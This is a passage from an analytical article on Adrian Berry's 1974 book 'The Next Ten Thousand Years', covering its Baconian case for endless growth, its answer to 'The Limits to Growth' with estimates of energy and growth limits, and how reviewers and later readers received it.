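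Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At the 5 °C of Dyson's shell, this is about 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's output could power around 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum.

Bradbury's citation connects Berry's book with the idea of an artificial mind the size of a planetary system, but it does not show that Berry had thought of one, because Bradbury could have cited him only for the dismantling of planets. Dyson's sphere was meant as a place to live, and Berry's probably was too, since his readers remember colonies on Venus and flying cities. In Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, the sunlight and most of the material go to the computers instead, and people need not live there.

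## Berry's case for unlimited growth and how the book was received

Dismantling Jupiter would take an industry trillions of times larger than today's, so Berry needed a reason to think that growth would continue for thousands of years. He drew on history to argue that Francis Bacon had started a trend that nobody could stop, and that people would replace any resource that ran out.

### Bacon and the trend towards mechanisation

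Bacon was a lawyer who became Lord Chancellor of England. He argued that people could improve their lives by extending their knowledge of the world, a message that Lancaster University's *Assault on the scholastic 'form' framework* calls essentially political. He wanted investigators to collect observations, experiment and work up gradually to general laws. The founders of the Royal Society took him as their inspiration in 1660.

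According to an admiring reader on Goodreads, Berry also credited Bacon with the industrial revolution, capitalism, free trade, the success of the British Empire and even MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which dates from 1909. In a passage the reader copied from the last chapter, Berry wrote that two important twentieth-century rulers had rebelled against Bacon's philosophy. Hitler drove scientists out of Germany and lost, and Mao Zedong changed his policy when he saw that it was ruining China. Berry predicted that all later rebellions would fail too, whatever their ideology, and warned that the rebels might get the answer Japan got at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

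The best argument for this view is that countries compete, and Berry's examples point towards it. Science makes a country richer and better armed. A country that turns against science falls behind its rivals, then either changes course or loses to them. So the trend can survive almost any number of hostile governments, as long as one powerful country keeps to it. Japan shut out most foreigners for two centuries, but began to industrialise soon after American warships arrived in 1853.

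Berry's examples are poor, since neither Hitler nor Mao rejected mechanisation. Hitler's government persecuted physicists but was very keen on machines. Its engineers built the first long-range rocket, and some of them later designed the one that took Apollo to the Moon. Mao tried to multiply China's steel output in the late 1950s, and China tested an atomic bomb in 1964. The Moon landings stopped mainly because the American government wanted to spend less on them, not because of an ideology. Berry's law also seems hard to disprove, because he could call any interruption a delay.

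A trend of three and a half centuries is weak evidence about the next hundred centuries. A reviewer of a different book in The Spectator (1975) complained that optimists often had no better argument than that society had always survived the next twelve months, and the complaint also applies to Berry. If the chance of a permanent collapse were one in a thousand each year, society would probably survive for almost 700 years, but its chance of surviving for ten thousand would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For even odds of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 14,000. Berry listed "a holocaust" among the attacks that progress would survive, but competition between scientific countries also produces weapons.

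Other writers have used Bacon for different purposes. According to Physics World, the novelist Anthony Burgess blamed terrorism on "a Baconian faith" in 1978, wrongly claiming that Bacon wanted to destroy the past to create a new future. The biochemist Terence Kealey attacked Bacon as the source of the idea that the state should pay for pure science, and argued that markets would direct research better. *A fictitious Bacon*, a review in Prospect, accused Kealey of misrepresenting Bacon's thought, career and personality. Berry apparently saw Bacon as a founder of the free market, which is a big claim given that Bacon died 150 years before Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*.

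According to Alex, a critical Goodreads reader, Berry went further in the closing chapter, arguing that his path of progress was so uniquely possible that the universe might be optimised for it. Alex adds that Berry seemed to see no alternative based on renewable energy. If so, he overlooked one in his own book, the Dyson sphere, which is solar power on the largest possible scale.

### *The Limits to Growth* and Berry's answer

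A young team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth*. They had learned computer modelling from Jay Forrester, the founder of the field, and were backed by the Volkswagen Foundation and the Club of Rome, an international forum. They modelled five trends, which Daily Friend's *limits to growth affirmed wrongly again* (2021) lists as industrialisation, population growth, malnutrition, the depletion of nonrenewable resources and damage to the environment.

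Their model, World3, treats the world as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another from year to year. Industry grows because people reinvest part of what it makes, and it shrinks as machines wear out. Suppose, using round numbers rather than the team's, that factories and equipment make goods worth a third of their own value each year, that people reinvest 24 percent of those goods, and that 5 percent of the equipment wears out. Investment adds 8 percent and wear removes 5, so industry grows by 3 percent a year.

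Now suppose the best ores and oilfields run out. Companies have to dig deeper and process more rock for each tonne of metal, which ties up a fraction *f* of all equipment. Only the rest can make goods, so the growth rate becomes 8(1 − *f*) − 5 percent. It reaches zero when mining and drilling take three-eighths of the equipment. Beyond that point industry shrinks while its ores keep getting worse.

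In World3 the decline then spreads to food, because farms need machinery and fertiliser. Population keeps rising for some time, since many young people have not yet had children, and then falls as the death rate climbs. The team called this pattern "overshoot". When the team doubled the supply of resources, industry grew for longer, but pollution brought it down instead. *Believing Cassandra*, a later account of the project, reports that the model showed collapse almost regardless of whether the estimates were optimistic or pessimistic.

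The team forecast limits within a century only if trends continued unchanged. In *Limits to Growth*, a review of the 30-year update, Hines (2005) quotes the most probable result as "a rather sudden and uncontrolled decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book also described ways to avoid this decline by ending growth deliberately.

Berry's opening chapter attacked predictions of this kind, though his readers do not mention whether he named *The Limits to Growth*. They record only one specific reply. According to Alex on Goodreads, Berry argued that people could rely on nuclear fusion and plastics when oil and metal ran out. Alex thinks this shows a lack of curiosity, presumably because plastics come from oil.

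With enough energy, chemists can fill that gap by making plastic from the carbon in carbon dioxide and the hydrogen in water. A kilogram of polyethylene, the most common plastic, releases about 46 million joules when it burns, so making it from those ingredients takes at least as much. For the roughly 400 million tonnes of plastic the world now produces each year, the minimum is about 2 × 10¹⁹ joules, or 3 percent of current energy use. Real factories would need several times more. Berry's answer therefore depends almost entirely on fusion, and more than fifty years later no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

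The argument was already two years old when Berry's book came out, and economists had made a more general objection. MasterResource, a blog that favours free markets in energy, quotes Robert Solow's verdict that such "Doomsday Models" were worthless as science. It also reports that critics who altered the model got contrary results, and that another critic summed up the exercise as "Malthus in, Malthus out", a reference to Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population would always tend to outrun food. In Britain, Sussex University Press published a book of criticism, *Thinking about the future*, in 1973. WorldCat's record describes essays on the model's treatment of population, resources, pollution and energy.

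The most persuasive objection to World3 is that it left out inventions nobody had yet thought of. *Malthus Repackaged*, a 1978 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, argued that books of this type described "a future without technological surprise" and concluded that society should encourage invention. This is probably the best case for Berry's optimism, and it does not depend on Bacon, but it gives no reason to expect an invention to arrive before a particular shortage.

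The record since 1974 favours Berry on raw materials. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025) points out that raw materials have become cheaper and more plentiful, while poverty has fallen sharply and famine has become rare. But it groups together 1970s forecasts of catastrophe that had different deadlines, and the hundred-year forecast in *The Limits to Growth* runs until 2072.

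The researcher Gaya Herrington tested the model in 2020 against data on ten factors, including population, industrial output, food and pollution. The encyclopedia article *The Limits to Growth* summarises the result as broadly consistent with the 1972 projections, while Daily Friend dismisses this type of study as no better than the original. The agreement is weak evidence of a coming collapse because, before the peak, a world heading for collapse looks much like one that will keep growing.

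### How long growth could continue

Exponential growth runs into physical limits however inventive people are. In 1974, people used energy at a rate of about 8 × 10¹² watts. At Dyson's growth rate of 1 percent a year, energy use would grow about a trillionfold in 2,800 years, to 2 percent of the Sun's output, and would reach all of it about 370 years later. At the 5 percent a year that was normal in the 1960s, energy use would reach the Sun's full output in about 650 years.

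After that they would have to use other stars. Suppose people spread out at the speed of light and start using each star as soon as they reach it. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun, so in *t* years they could reach about 0.017*t*³ stars. If every star were as bright as the Sun, which is a generous assumption, they would need 1.01^*t* stars. The stars within reach are more than enough at first, but exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth, in this case after about 1,860 years, when both numbers are around 100 million.

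Growth of 1 percent a year would therefore have to end about 5,000 years after 1974, halfway through Berry's period. His argument depends more than it seems to on his suggestion that holes in space might provide short cuts to the stars, because growth must slow down without them. Alex calls the description of these holes "pretty ropey". Even with such short cuts, ten thousand years of 1 percent growth would multiply energy use by about 10⁴³, far more than all the stars in the observable universe could supply.

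This does not rule out the Dyson sphere, or a very rich civilisation that grows slowly or not at all. But it means *The Limits to Growth* was right in principle, since growth by a fixed percentage has to end, even if it was wrong about how soon. Population growth may end much earlier because people are having fewer children, which has little to do with resources. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s.

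Alex's main complaint on Goodreads is that Berry inconsistently tried to refute the fear of scarcity at the start of the book, then frequently used scarcity to justify huge projects such as settling the Moon. A possible defence is that Berry thought resources were limited on Earth but abundant beyond it, which would make a shortage a reason to leave. According to *Berry, Adrian M. 1937-*, he believed that Earth would not be able to meet all of humanity's needs and that people would industrialise the solar system.

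Waste heat gives this defence some support. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and fusion would add to the roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts that Earth absorbs from the Sun. If energy use grew by 1 percent a year from 1974, waste heat would reach a tenth of that amount in about 735 years and warm the planet by more than 6 °C. An industry that kept growing would have to move much of its work into space, even if it never ran short of any metal.

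Metal shortages are a much worse reason to settle the Moon. Lunar rock contains plenty of iron, aluminium and titanium, but so does Earth's crust. Long before prices rose high enough to pay for importing these metals from the Moon, companies would mine poorer ores on Earth, recycle more or switch to other materials, as Berry expected. Lunar metal makes more sense for building in space, because lifting a kilogram away from the Moon takes about 1/22 of the energy needed to lift it away from Earth.

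The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill developed this alternative in the same years. Times Higher Education's *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray* reports that he began working on space colonies in a 1969 seminar for physics students and came to think that homes in orbit for thousands of people would refute *The Limits to Growth*. McCray, a historian, calls O'Neill a "visioneer", someone who goes beyond speculation to produce detailed designs. Berry, a journalist, shared O'Neill's conclusion, but readers of his book do not describe any comparable engineering in it.

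### Reviews in 1974

*Berry, Adrian M. 1937-* briefly quotes three reviews from 1974. The science fiction novelist Brian Aldiss reviewed the book in the *New Statesman*, a left-wing weekly, on 17 May. He recommended it as a sort of science fiction, to be enjoyed for "the breadth and bleakness of its vision", but thought that as factual speculation it was "too carelessly littered with assumptions" that Berry had not challenged. Aldiss had published a history of science fiction the year before, so he knew how old many of these ideas were. "Bleakness" is a surprising word for such an optimistic book. The quotation does not explain it, but Aldiss may have disliked a future in which people take planets apart for materials.

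The two American reviews appeared in magazines that help librarians decide what to buy. Robert Molyneux, in the July *Library Journal*, was enthusiastic and called the book "everything it promises to be". The November review in *Choice*, which serves university libraries, was less favorable. Its anonymous critic thought that Berry's science "can't be faulted" but that some of his extrapolations were poorly supported. The praise for the science was too generous, given the algae on Venus. Aldiss made much the same criticism of the extrapolations.

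None of these quotations mentions computers or intelligent machines, but each is only a sentence or two long, so the full reviews may have discussed the subject. Other papers and magazines probably also reviewed the book, since it had a major publisher on each side of the Atlantic and Berry worked for a national newspaper.

Critics of Berry's later books made similar comments. *Time* praised *The Iron Sun* in 1977 for its "refreshing faith" in science, while the physicist Derek Raine called it "entirely misconceived" in *The Times Literary Supplement*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes *The Iron Sun* as lively but not altogether rigorous, and *The Giant Leap* as something like a libertarian tract. It makes neither criticism of *The Next Ten Thousand Years*. The science writer Matt Ridley, reviewing a collection of Berry's columns in Berry's own newspaper, thought he was best on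 astronomy and weakest when angry about politics. Ridley's examples included pollution and the effect of technology on jobs, which both matter to any forecast of endless mechanisation.

### Later readers

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the book a bestseller but gives no sales figures. The book has at least lasted better than Berry's others. *Adrian Berry (1937–2016)*, a page on the cataloguing site LibraryThing, lists 100 copies owned by members, compared with 79 of *Galileo and the Dolphins* and 62 of *The Next 500 Years*. One member, apparently reviewing this book, found it interesting and Berry knowledgeable, but thought it was from the 1950s.

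Forty-five people have rated the book on Goodreads, giving it an average of about 3.9 out of 5. They are a small group who chose to read or remember an old book, so the score is not evidence of what people thought in 1974. The written reviews are more divided than the average suggests, in large part because of politics. The reader who copied out the passage on Bacon found Berry's confidence in "the British Way" inspiring. José Uría, writing in Spanish in 2017, thought a radical ideology tied to one historical period spoiled the book, though its ideas about settling other worlds and engineering on an astronomical scale partly saved it.

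They also disagree about the science. Alex found the explanations of relativity and protein synthesis so bad that he went back to the original 1970s research to work out what Berry meant, and he thought other writers had covered the rest better. Robert Day, who had owned the book since he was a teenager, asked in 2012 why nobody had started on the flying cities and the colonies on Venus.
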